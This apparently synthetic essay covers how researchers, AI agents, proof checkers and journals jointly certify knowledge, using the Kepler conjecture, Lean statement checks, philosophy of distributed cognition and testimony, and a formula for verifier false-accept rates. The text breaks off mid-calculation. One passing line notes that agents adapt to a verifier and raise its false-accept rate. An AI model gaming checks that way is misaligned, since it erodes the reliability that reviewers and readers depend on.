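# Composite cognition: how human researchers, AI agents, verifiers and institutions produce knowledge together

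## The parts of the system and the path of a claim

Composite cognition is the production of knowledge by human researchers, AI agents, verifiers and institutions working together. For example, a mathematician might pick a conjecture, a language model drafts a proof, a program checks each step, and a journal decides whether to publish the proof. These four parts form a joint system, and the practical question is when to rely on its results. Researchers have always shared their work among colleagues, instruments and libraries, but software can now do much of the work between choosing a problem and deciding whether to publish the result, faster than the people at either end can follow.

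"Composite cognition" is not a settled term. A first search found no founding text for it, so nobody can safely credit it to an author or a year. The nearest wording is in *Cognition spaces* (2026), which treats a human and an AI system in sustained exchange as a "composite cognitive system" and sorts such pairs by the complexity of the AI, the human's control over the interaction, and the depth of the exchange. Related terms overlap with it considerably. "Distributed cognition" means thinking spread over people and their tools. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) uses "human-AI joint cognitive systems", with a driver and an onboard AI agent sharing the driving as one example. "Human-AI co-creation" and "hybrid reasoning" are looser labels. Clinical researchers also use the term "cognition composite", but for something unrelated. In *DNA methylation-based measures of biological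 aging and cognitive decline over 16-years*, it is an average of one person's scores on a set of mental tests, including reasoning, digit span and sustained attention.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that two people can hold the same position in a workflow but differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the AI system or through it. This difference matters a good deal for checking. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the software's marks gives a second opinion, but one who looks only where the marks are gives rather less than that, even though both would have the same place on an organisation chart.

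### Four parts and five steps

Researchers are the people who set the problem and put their names to the answer. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps with tools (a search engine, a programming environment, sometimes a laboratory robot), often alongside other agents. A verifier is anything that tests a claim before people accept it, such as an experiment, a referee, a checking program or another model. Institutions are journals, conferences and expert communities, and their particular role is to certify results by publicly declaring them accepted.

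A claim goes through five steps on its way from idea to common property. Each can fail in its own way.

| Step | Who mostly does it | How it can fail | What can still catch the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researchers | The question is trivial, badly posed or already answered | Referees who judge importance; readers who ignore the answer |
| Producing a candidate answer | Researchers and AI agents | A false step, a bug, an invented source | A verifier |
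| Checking it | Verifiers | A wrong claim passes, or the check covers a different claim from the one people care about | A second, independent verifier; a referee who reads the statement closely |
| Certifying it | Institutions | Approval without an adequate check, or years of delay for a sound result | Replication by another team; correction or retraction |
| Putting it to use | Researchers, AI agents, engineers | People stretch the result past its conditions or build on a hidden error | Later work that fails to fit |

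Failures at the top of the table are harder to catch than they look, because a verifier can confirm a correct answer to a worthless question. Failures at the bottom are caught only when someone eventually notices them by chance.

Current AI systems cover less of this path than their descriptions suggest. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides the workflow of an automated researcher into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. The first two are part of choosing the question and the other four are part of producing an answer, although running an experiment can also check an answer. In this scheme, the system evaluates its own output. A system that completes all six stages has produced a manuscript that has not yet been independently checked, certified or used.

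### A proof that twelve referees could not finish

The whole path was in place before language models, as the Kepler conjecture shows. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. The choice of question was easy to defend, because David Hilbert had put the conjecture on his list of important problems in 1900 and no one had proved it since. There had also been false claims of a proof. Around 1990 the Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang announced one, and the American mathematician Thomas Hales published counterexamples to it after a heated dispute.

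Hales and Sam Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998. The argument starts by reducing a problem about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. Any counterexample would produce a pattern among those neighbours that can be drawn as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. A computer lists every graph that could belong to a counterexample, and further computation shows that no real arrangement of balls fits any of them. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describes the full proof as a 300-page text and three programs: one to classify the graphs, one to solve the linear optimisation problems that rule them out, and one to prove about a thousand inequalities. He and Ferguson wrote separate programs for the inequalities, in different programming languages, and compared them to find bugs. The people with the most to gain from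 a positive result therefore did some of the checking themselves, while producing the proof.

Peer review came next. An editor sends a manuscript to experts who had no part in the work. They judge whether the methods and reasoning support the conclusion and whether the conclusion is worth having, then report back. The authors revise, and the editor decides. Referees seldom redo the work. They test whether the written case persuades a competent outsider, and the procedure presupposes that the authors have already done their own checking. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, make this prior checking a formal requirement. However much of the work a machine did, authors may present a claim as warranted only if they have completed a human-controlled verification and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it. They add that completing the verification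 does not guarantee that the claim is true.

Reviewing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took years. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the papers to a panel of twelve referees, who Hales says became exhausted and quit. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that after four years the panel declared itself 99 per cent sure. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review, according to which the referees checked many individual assertions and found them essentially correct every time. But Henry Cohn, an editor at the journal that later published the formal proof, says in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that a complete check would have taken more time and effort than the referees could give.

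The *Annals* published the proof in 2005, but the full version did not appear until 2006. The editors of the *Annals* published a policy on computer-assisted proofs alongside it, under which the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line" and referees would look instead at how the authors had guarded against error. The editors were honestly describing a weaker kind of certification. Nobody had found a fatal flaw, but a single proof by two authors had exhausted review capacity, the number of claims that competent people can examine in a given time.

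### What a proof checker does

In January 2003, with the review still unfinished, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to verify the proof without relying on referees. The project aimed to produce a formalization, which is a version of the theorem and its proof in a language that a proof checker can read. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. Most such programs also help the user build the proof, and mathematicians call these proof assistants.

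An ordinary fact makes the idea concrete. The sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the proof checker that most current AI work in mathematics uses, one can write:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line is the statement, which covers any two natural numbers *a* and *b*. An even number is twice a natural number, so 2*a* and 2*b* stand for any two even numbers, and the right-hand side writes their sum as twice a natural number too. The second line is the proof. It cites a rule from Lean's library, that 2 × (*a* + *b*) equals 2*a* + 2*b*, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of the equation. If the second line cited an unrelated rule, Lean would reject the proof.

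Now suppose an author types *a* instead of *b* in both the equation and the proof. Lean accepts the result, since 2*a* + 2*a* does equal 2 × (*a* + *a*), but the theorem now covers only an even number added to itself. Lean cannot detect the mistake because it has no access to what the author meant. A person has to perform a statement check, which means confirming that the formal statement matches what people take the theorem to mean. The course text *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separates translating the statement from finding a proof that the machine accepts, and treats the match between statement and intention as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. The check takes a few seconds for two lines of code, but it can take considerable effort for a theorem that rests on hundreds of earlier definitions.

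Trust in a proof checker depends on its kernel, the small part that must be correct for the checker's verdicts to count. Large and complicated software may search for proofs, fill in gaps and offer shortcuts, but every inference must go through the kernel, which only applies the basic rules. A bug in the outer software can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. Flyspeck mainly used the checker HOL Light, whose logic has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and whose kernel is a few hundred lines long. Lean has several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this helps because a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

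Hales and colleagues call a formal proof in HOL Light more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has passed ordinary peer review. Most specialists would probably agree, at least about whether the steps follow. But this is the judgment of people who had spent years on such a proof, and they give no measured error rate for either method. Formal checks can also mislead in ways that a small kernel does not prevent.

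### The formal proof, and what it certified

The Flyspeck team finished in August 2014. The work took an estimated 20 person-years, mainly in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and produced about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part of the proof in about five hours, but checking the inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

The team took trouble over the statement, because people would have to read it. They fixed the radius of every ball at 1, so that a packing is just a set of centres no two of which are closer than 2. The formal theorem then concerns a large spherical container of radius *r*. For every packing there is a constant *c* such that, whenever *r* is at least 1, the number of centres inside the container is at most

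π*r*³/√18 + *c r*².

The first term is the number of balls that would fit at a density of 74 per cent. The second allows for irregularities at the wall of the container. It grows only with the square of *r*, so its share of the total approaches zero as the container grows, and Kepler's original claim follows in the limit. A large part of what the 20 years of work achieved is that a reader with some university mathematics can confirm all this in a few minutes, without reading the half million lines behind it.

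Along the way the team corrected hundreds of small errors and repaired one mistake that was more serious, in the hardest estimate of the original text. The referees had missed a real gap, but nothing the team found overturned the theorem, so their general confidence was justified. Hales had rebuilt the argument to suit the computer, with a new way of cutting up space and a new set of inequalities, so the formal proof establishes the theorem without verifying the 1998 proof that the referees struggled with. The team says it cannot vouch for the 1998 text or its programs.

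*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had set the ultimate aim of a complete proof inside a single proof assistant, but the project fell short of it. The classification of graphs was done in a different program, Isabelle, and a person translated its final statement into HOL Light, where the rest of the proof takes it as an assumption. No machine checks that the two statements match, so people have to, and Hales calls this hand translation the weakest link in the project.

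Replication gave some further protection. In the experimental sciences, another team repeats a study, ideally with new data, to see whether it gets the same result. This tests whether the finding depended on luck, a quirk of one laboratory, or a mistake in the first analysis. Computational work allows an easier form of replication, in which others run the same code again. At least three parties ran all of Flyspeck's verifications: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Such reruns can expose a faulty machine or a missing file, but they repeat any mistake in the code or the statement being proved. Mark Adams exported the main part of the proof to another checker, HOL Zero, which confirmed it. Because his test used a different verifier, it could have caught a fault in HOL Light itself.

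Mathematicians have since used one inequality from the proof to help settle two other open problems in geometry, the strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture. Certification lets people build on a result in this way, but an error missed during certification can spread to later work. The Indian Express reports that when OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a sign error in one invalidated two others that depended on it, and the company withdrew all three the next day.

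Agents have since changed the scale of the work. A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis arrived in November 2026 as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, more than thirty times the size of Flyspeck. Flyspeck is also a single case, described mostly by its central figure, in a field that has proof checkers. We therefore can't infer from it how often such a chain succeeds when agents write the claims, or how the chain works in a chemistry laboratory.

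Those questions need several kinds of evidence. It takes philosophical argument to decide whether anybody *knows* a theorem whose proof nobody has read. Formal models can show how much a second verifier adds when it tends to miss the same errors as the first, provided the models' assumptions hold. Audits of proof checkers show which errors can get past a kernel or go unnoticed in a formal statement. Case reports from mathematics and the laboratory sciences show that something can happen, but not how often. Measuring frequency requires observing many papers and reviews, but causes are hard to separate in such data. Controlled experiments can separate causes, though they usually use short tasks. Researchers' testimony is the best source on what they feel they have understood or lost, but a poor one on whether a given result is correct. Journal rules and reform proposals show whom an institution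 would hold accountable if a certified result turned out to be wrong.

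## Philosophical arguments about who knows the result

On the usual philosophical account, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. A mathematician who works alone has both the belief and the grounds in their own head. In a joint system, the mathematician may believe a theorem while the grounds for it are in a proof that an AI agent wrote and only a proof checker has gone through. Philosophers were arguing about cases like this long before language models existed, using examples involving ships, notebooks, physics experiments and coloured maps.

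### A position that no sailor computes

The ship example comes from Hutchins (1995), a cognitive anthropologist who watched US Navy navigation teams at work. *Cognition in the Wild* describes a vessel he calls the *Palau* entering San Diego harbour, where the team needs a new position about every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the routine. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look through telescopic sights at three landmarks and read the direction of each as an angle. They report the angles over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws a line on the chart for each angle, and the ship is where the lines meet. Up to ten people take part, and none of them is aware of everything going on.

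Hutchins argues that working out a ship's position is a cognitive task because it involves transforming information into an answer. No member of the crew performs the whole task, and no one could in the time available. He concludes that the crew and its sights, charts and rulers perform it together, and that such a system can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from studying the members one at a time. In one case he describes, an engineering failure disabled a piece of navigational equipment as a large ship came into harbour. After some chaos, the team settled into a new division of work. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the organization discovered this solution before any participant did, since each person had only been adjusting to what their own job seemed to need.

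Coordination can produce a correct answer without anyone or anything knowing that it is correct. A colony of ants settles on a short route to food, for example, but few people would credit the colony with knowing geometry. Saying that a group "discovered" a result therefore doesn't show that the group knows it.

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepted nearly all of Hutchins's account but held that only people know the result. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he observes that only the navigator, and perhaps an assistant, knows the ship's position until they tell the others. He was partly answering the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who had studied the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and concluded that the experiment itself had become the knower. Giere thinks we can avoid this conclusion by saying impersonally that "it has been scientifically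 established that p." No individual could have produced the result alone, but individuals can know it in the ordinary way once they hear of it. *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* takes the same position and attributes all the agency in such systems to the humans.

Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that Giere's version still bears all the marks of individual cognition, and *Cognición distribuida* presents two recent attempts to specify when a whole system can reasonably be said to have mental properties. But Giere's position assumes less, and the ship case doesn't seem to require more, because the chain ends with a navigator who has the answer. The position would be harder to defend if an AI agent produced a theorem whose statement no person could follow, because no one would then fill the navigator's role.

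Giere also offers a test of where a system ends. His example is a particle accelerator in Indiana that runs on electricity from Montana coal. The coal makes the output possible but doesn't affect what the output is, so the mine is outside the system. A computer in Montana that processed the data would be inside. Giere is inclined to include anything that affects the quality of the output, even if nobody knows about it. By that test, a language model's training data belongs to the joint system, and thousands of people have contributed to proofs they will never hear about.

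Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found surprisingly high rates of error in the navigation teams on every ship they observed, yet the teams caught virtually all of the errors themselves. This is partly because two lines are enough to fix a position, so the teams can use a third as a check. The three lines form a small triangle, which grows if any one of them is wrong. The order of promotion also helps. Sailors read angles before they move up to plotting them, so a plotter who receives an odd number knows from experience how such numbers go wrong. The sailors at the sights often treat an angle as just three digits, and so miss mistakes that would be obvious to someone thinking of it as a direction. A laboratory that gave all its junior work to AI agents would still have redundant checks, but the people checking the work would no longer have learned its typical errors by doing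 it themselves.

### The notebook and the AI agent

A different argument treats the outside resource as part of one person's mind. *The Extended Mind*, by Clark and Chalmers, uses the example of Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

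Clark and Chalmers then make the same claim about beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious step. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook of useful facts that he always carries, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. An opponent can reply that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, and that nobody explains Inga's behaviour through her beliefs about her memory.

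Four features of the case support the claim:

- Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the fourth criterion arguable and the other three crucial. They also think the internet would usually fail several of the four.

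An AI agent could pass the first two tests for a researcher who uses it all day, although its supplier can replace the model overnight and its answer to the same question may change from one day to the next. It fails the fourth whenever it produces something new, because nobody can have endorsed a proof before it existed. The third condition is the main difficulty, because an agent that can be wrong calls for scrutiny, and someone who scrutinises an answer does not endorse it automatically. The agent therefore remains outside the mind of a careful researcher, and comes closest to being part of the mind when the researcher is careless. As with the radiologist in the first section, a second opinion is useful only if it is somewhat independent of the first.

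An agent's disagreement is another reason to doubt that it is part of the researcher's mind. Clark and Chalmers do allow one person's beliefs to reside partly in someone else, such as a spouse or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and access. But an agent that regularly objects to the researcher's plans resembles a colleague far more than a memory.

Even if an agent did qualify, the researcher might still not know the result. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote down that the museum is on 51st Street. On their view, the twin believes this, and his belief is false. Their argument is about where a belief is located, but knowledge also requires truth and good grounds. On one prominent view, it also requires that the person deserve credit for reaching the truth through their own abilities. In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus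 got Right*, Wheeler asks what happens to that view if some of those abilities are outside the head. Sabinus was a rich Roman whom Seneca ridiculed for buying slaves who had memorised Homer and Hesiod, and then regarding their learning as his own. A researcher who puts an agent's proof in a paper may be open to the same criticism.

In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins proposes moving from local examples of extended mind to the whole cultural setting in which people think. That scale seems better for understanding research, since we learn little about referees, journals or colleagues by studying one person with one device.

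### Reasons that somebody else holds

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) examines how colleagues rely on one another, using the example of an experimental physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their co-authors had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig argues that each author has good reason to think the others have good reasons for their parts of the work, and that this is itself a good reason to believe what they say. He concludes that an author can rationally believe the final result while holding only a fraction of the evidence for it. Epistemic dependence means relying on others for reasons that one has not examined and often could not examine.

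Whether the author also *knows* the result is a further question. Hardwig sees two ways to hold that the result is known. Either people can know things through other people's evidence, or the community is the knower. Someone who rejects both has to say that nobody knows the result, and that nobody knows most of modern physics either.

The best reply is that the author has another sort of evidence. She knows her colleagues' training and track records, and can reason from these that their numbers are probably right. This is true, but she learned about the track records largely from other people, so she still depends on what others tell her. Hardwig concluded in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientific knowledge rests partly on character. A colleague has to be honest, competent and careful, and realistic about the limits of what they know.

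Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) separates trust from mere reliance by what happens when each fails. A person who lets us down has betrayed us, whereas a shelf that collapses has only disappointed us. A colleague who writes "I checked this" puts their reputation at stake and will have to answer for the claim, but an AI agent can write the same sentence with nothing at stake.

A proof checker has nothing at stake either, but people can rely on it because its kernel is small enough for specialists to inspect and anyone can rerun the check. AI agents have neither a colleague's reputation to lose nor a kernel that people can inspect. That leaves their measured record on similar tasks, and a good record on easy problems may be a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

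Some philosophers think the emphasis on persons was a mistake. *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* draws on the discussion of dividing mental labour by Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. It argues that a "personalist requirement" in theories of testimony cannot account for how people acquire and pass on knowledge. If this is right, we can sometimes trust a well-designed procedure without trusting any particular person in it, which would make joint systems easier to defend as sources of knowledge. It would not settle who is to blame for a mistake. Stoyanov and Ilieva make the related point that distributing cognitive work does not determine who bears moral responsibility for the outcome.

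### A proof that nobody can survey

Mathematics long seemed to be an exception to this, because a reader could in principle check a proof without trusting anybody, until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. If it were false, there would be a smallest map that needed five colours. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in that map. They then showed that if the map contained any of these arrangements, it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours, which is a contradiction. A computer did this second part in more than a thousand hours, and no one could have checked it by hand.

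Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always taken a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. Nobody can survey the Appel–Haken proof, so anyone who accepts the four-color theorem does so partly because a computer experiment succeeded. Tymoczko concluded that either the theorem lacks a proof in the traditional sense, or the idea of proof has changed to allow the sort of evidence that physicists use.

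Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. At first the other Martians can follow Simon's proofs. Later the proofs become too long to follow, but by then everyone trusts him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in an argument. Tymoczko thought the computer played much the same logical role as Simon, except that we have independent reasons to think computers are reliable. Today's AI agents are closer to Simon than to the computer used in the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem. That computer ran a program its users had written for one purpose, whereas people believe an agent largely because its earlier answers turned out well.

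In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argues that relying on a computer for a proof doesn't make knowledge of the theorem empirical, any more than relying on eyesight to read a proof does. Even in an ordinary proof, readers check little of what they rely on. A reader on page 40 relies on her memory of page 3, but she doesn't add "my memory is reliable" to the premises of the theorem, and usually couldn't defend it if she did. Burge says she has an entitlement, a legitimate ground for belief that a person can have without being able to state it. He had already argued that people are entitled to accept what others tell them intelligibly, unless they have stronger reasons for doubt. He then extended this to computers, because their intelligible output normally traces back to somebody's reasoning.

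I think most philosophers of mathematics would side with Burge about ordinary computation, if only because Tymoczko's standard rules out so many long proofs on paper. But Burge's entitlement holds only when there is no good reason for doubt. Users know that language models write fluent, intelligible arguments that are wrong, so they have a standing reason to doubt an agent's unchecked text and are not entitled to accept it. The entitlement can be restored if a proof checker accepts the argument, provided that somebody has also done the statement check.

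In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler version of the proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof checker Coq. The theorem is now about as certain as any in mathematics, but its proof is no easier for a person to survey than it was in 1976.

### When a group contradicts itself

If no individual has all the grounds, perhaps the group is the knower. A group would first need to have a coherent view, and this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a journal asks three referees about a formal proof. All three agree that the theorem is established if the formal statement matches the theorem and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and not otherwise. They vote like this:

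| | The statement matches | No unproved assumptions | The theorem is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Referee B | Yes | No | No |
| Referee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each referee is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give all members equal weight, and treat every proposition in the same way. No such rule always produces a complete and consistent group view when the propositions are connected as they are here.

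The journal can let the referees vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but then it accepts a theorem that two of its three referees reject. If they vote only on the conclusion, it rejects the paper but cannot give a reason that a majority shares. Pettit favours reasoning from the premises. He takes the result as a sign that groups can have minds of their own, because the group's view is no longer a simple function of its members' views on the same question.

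If the journal adds a third premise, for instance that the theorem is new, and each referee rejects a different one of the three, every premise passes by two votes to one. The journal then concludes that it should publish, although all three referees think it should not. This raises the question of whether the group *believes* that the paper is sound.

Jennifer Lackey's argument in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) would rule out group belief created only by a procedure or a joint declaration. Her example is a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for the sake of profit, to take the official position that it is safe. If official positions were beliefs, the company would be sincerely mistaken, but it is plainly lying. Lackey therefore holds that a group believes a claim only if a significant share of the members who matter to the decision believe it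 themselves, and the bases of their beliefs fit together when combined.

Defenders of group agency can fairly reply that outsiders deal with an institution's official position, and that readers, courts and other scientists need to be able to hold it to what it has declared, whatever its members privately thought. But this is an argument for accountability, which Lackey can accept without calling the declaration a belief. Her distinction applies directly to certification, a public act that can happen when nobody has adequate grounds. Papers that several AI agents wrote and several others refereed would be the extreme case, unless we are willing to say that agents have beliefs in the sense she needs.

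### Criticism and the division of effort

Helen Longino changed the question from what a group believes to how it treats objections. *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) argues that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, and that people are bad at noticing their own but can notice those of people who think differently. A community therefore earns the right to call its conclusions knowledge by exposing them to effective criticism, which has four conditions. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. It has to respond to criticism and sometimes change its mind. It needs public standards that members can appeal to. Finally, intellectual authority must be equal enough that a view cannot win just because powerful people hold it. Longino later softened this last condition to "tempered" equality to allow for differences in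 expertise.

The usual objection is that a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Longino can concede this, because no method in science guarantees truth, and her claim is about what makes acceptance reasonable. It is harder to say who belongs to the community. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, a report on a seminar, treats this as a question of standing, which means being recognized as a legitimate participant whose claims deserve consideration. Scientists have traditionally earned standing through a doctorate, publication and the response of their peers. The report asks whether an AI system that generates and validates results is a participant or a tool that someone uses, but does not answer the question.

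Longino's conditions are useful even without an answer. Posting hundreds of machine-written manuscripts online satisfies the first, since anyone may criticise them, but the second fails if review capacity is too small for anyone to read them. Ten agents built on one model can also exchange many objections while sharing the assumptions that an outsider would have questioned. They would resemble a critical community but have rather little of its value. How little depends on how strongly their errors correlate, which formal models can make precise. Hutchins concluded from his simulations that more communication is not always better, a result he called surprising.

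Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) explains why a community should want its members to disagree about what to try. Suppose chemists have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule, and one looks more promising. If every chemist only wants to use the best method, they all pick that one. But the hundredth person on the popular method adds very little, while the first person on the other might succeed where the rest fail, so the community does better if it splits. Kitcher argues that a desire for personal glory can produce this split, because it gives chemists a motive to leave the crowded field, where their chance of being first is small. Selfish scientists may therefore serve the community better than high-minded ones.

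Critics reply that scientists rarely know the odds well enough to divide themselves among methods this way, and that the desire for credit also encourages people to cut corners. Both objections are fair, but neither undermines the central claim that the best choice for one researcher can be bad for the group if everyone makes it. AI agents have no desire for credit that would lead them to try different methods. If a thousand copies of one model each picked the approach it rated highest, they would all tend to choose the same one, like Kitcher's high-minded chemists, so someone would have to assign the unpopular methods deliberately.

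### Knowing that a result holds and understanding why

The arguments so far have been about knowledge, but understanding is different and harder to get from someone else. In *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009), Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. The father tells his young son the cause. The boy now knows what caused the fire, but he has no idea how wiring could cause one and couldn't say whether different wiring would have saved the house. Understanding a result means grasping how it depends on its grounds, well enough to say what would change if those grounds changed. A person who learns a result by being told it still has to work to understand it.

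On this view, a mathematician who has read the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture and trusts the proof checker knows that the conjecture is true. But she may have no more idea why it is true than the boy had about the fire. Mathematicians have strong views about how much this lack of understanding matters.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that researchers may lack understanding without noticing. They describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand something better than they do, for example because a model predicts it with 97 per cent accuracy. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering all testable hypotheses when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they think a tool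 has no standpoint, or every standpoint, although it reflects the standpoints of its training data and developers. The last two illusions accompany what Messeri and Crockett call monocultures, in which one way of doing research, or one point of view, crowds out the others. They compare this to growing a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. Such monocultures combine Kitcher's problem with Longino's, and the researchers affected can't see it.

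Their evidence for the first illusion is good, but it is not mainly about scientists. In one experiment, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, without any basis. Other studies found that people who search the internet for explanations mistake access to information for knowledge of their own, and that students who answer test questions with AI help overestimate what they know. Experts working in their own field might be less prone to this. Messeri and Crockett think scientists are susceptible too, and point to overoptimistic claims in research that relies on machine learning, especially by people working outside their specialism. Their argument about monocultures is more of a forecast that these may form if present trends continue. They cite the growth of online surveys in social science, which led researchers to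 use questionnaires more and observe behaviour less.

One reply is that none of this is peculiar to AI. Hardwig's physicists depended on one another's unexamined reasons, and no doubt some of them overrated their grasp of the whole experiment. Messeri and Crockett admit that the illusion of depth is older than AI, but they think two things are new: the range of tasks that the tools may take over, and people's readiness to treat them as superhuman colleagues. A second reply is that knowledge without understanding can be well worth having. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. This reply seems right, and Messeri and Crockett don't deny it. They object to mistaking such knowledge for understanding, whereas the doctors knew that they couldn't explain how aspirin worked.

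A more hopeful reply is that better AI systems will explain their results, so that researchers' understanding catches up. Messeri and Crockett expect the opposite, because people may trust a more convincing system less critically. Neither side has much evidence yet, but the risk that researchers won't understand their results is growing. Jedlička (2026) says in *Quo Vadis?* that a human scientist's role can now shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. A scientist in that role has few of the usual chances to discover that they haven't understood something, such as when a calculation fails. Messeri and Crockett see less risk where people use AI for work they could have done themselves given enough time, and they recommend teams whose members think in different ways and come from different backgrounds.

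How much understanding a researcher owes the reader is partly a matter for institutional rules, and philosophical positions on it differ. For Burge, a mathematician who accepts a theorem only because Lean accepted the proof has done enough. Stoyanov and Ilieva's framework requires more. A responsible author must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference and be ready to defend it against objections, but need not be able to repeat every operation.

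## Formal models of checking and its limits

How far people can rely on a claim that a verifier has accepted depends on the share of submitted claims that are true (*p*), the share of true claims the verifier accepts (*s*), and the share of false claims it accepts (*f*, its false-accept rate).

Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. It accepts 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so only 68 per cent of the 140 accepted claims are true. The verifier judges 95 per cent of all claims correctly, but there are nine false claims for every true one, so even a low error rate on false claims leads it to accept many of them.

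In general, the share of accepted claims that are true is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *ps* is the share of submitted claims that are true and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*f* is the share that are false and accepted. If half the submitted claims were true, 95 per cent of the claims the same verifier accepted would be true. If only 20 in 1,000 were true, the figure would be 28 per cent. A laboratory that uses agents to generate many more speculative claims can therefore make its accepted results less reliable without changing how it checks them. In the original example, halving *f* raises the proportion of accepted claims that are true from 68 to 81 per cent, whereas accepting every true claim raises it only to 69 per cent.

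The formula follows from the definitions, but its inputs are hard to measure. Estimating *f* requires a set of claims already known to be false, and these are probably easier to judge than new claims. For open problems, *p* is a guess. The formula also treats *f* as fixed, but *f* changes once agents adapt to the verifier.

### When a second checker helps

One remedy is to have a second, equally accurate verifier check the 140 accepted claims. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it accepts 5 per cent of the 45 false claims, or about two, and about 90 of the 95 true ones. The share of true claims rises to 98 per cent. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it accepts all 140 again and the share stays at 68 per cent.

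Most real pairs of verifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same claims. Let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts on false claims, from 0 for independent verdicts to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both accept a false claim is then *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*). The same formula with *s* in place of *f* gives the chance that both accept a true claim. In the running example, with the same ρ for both:

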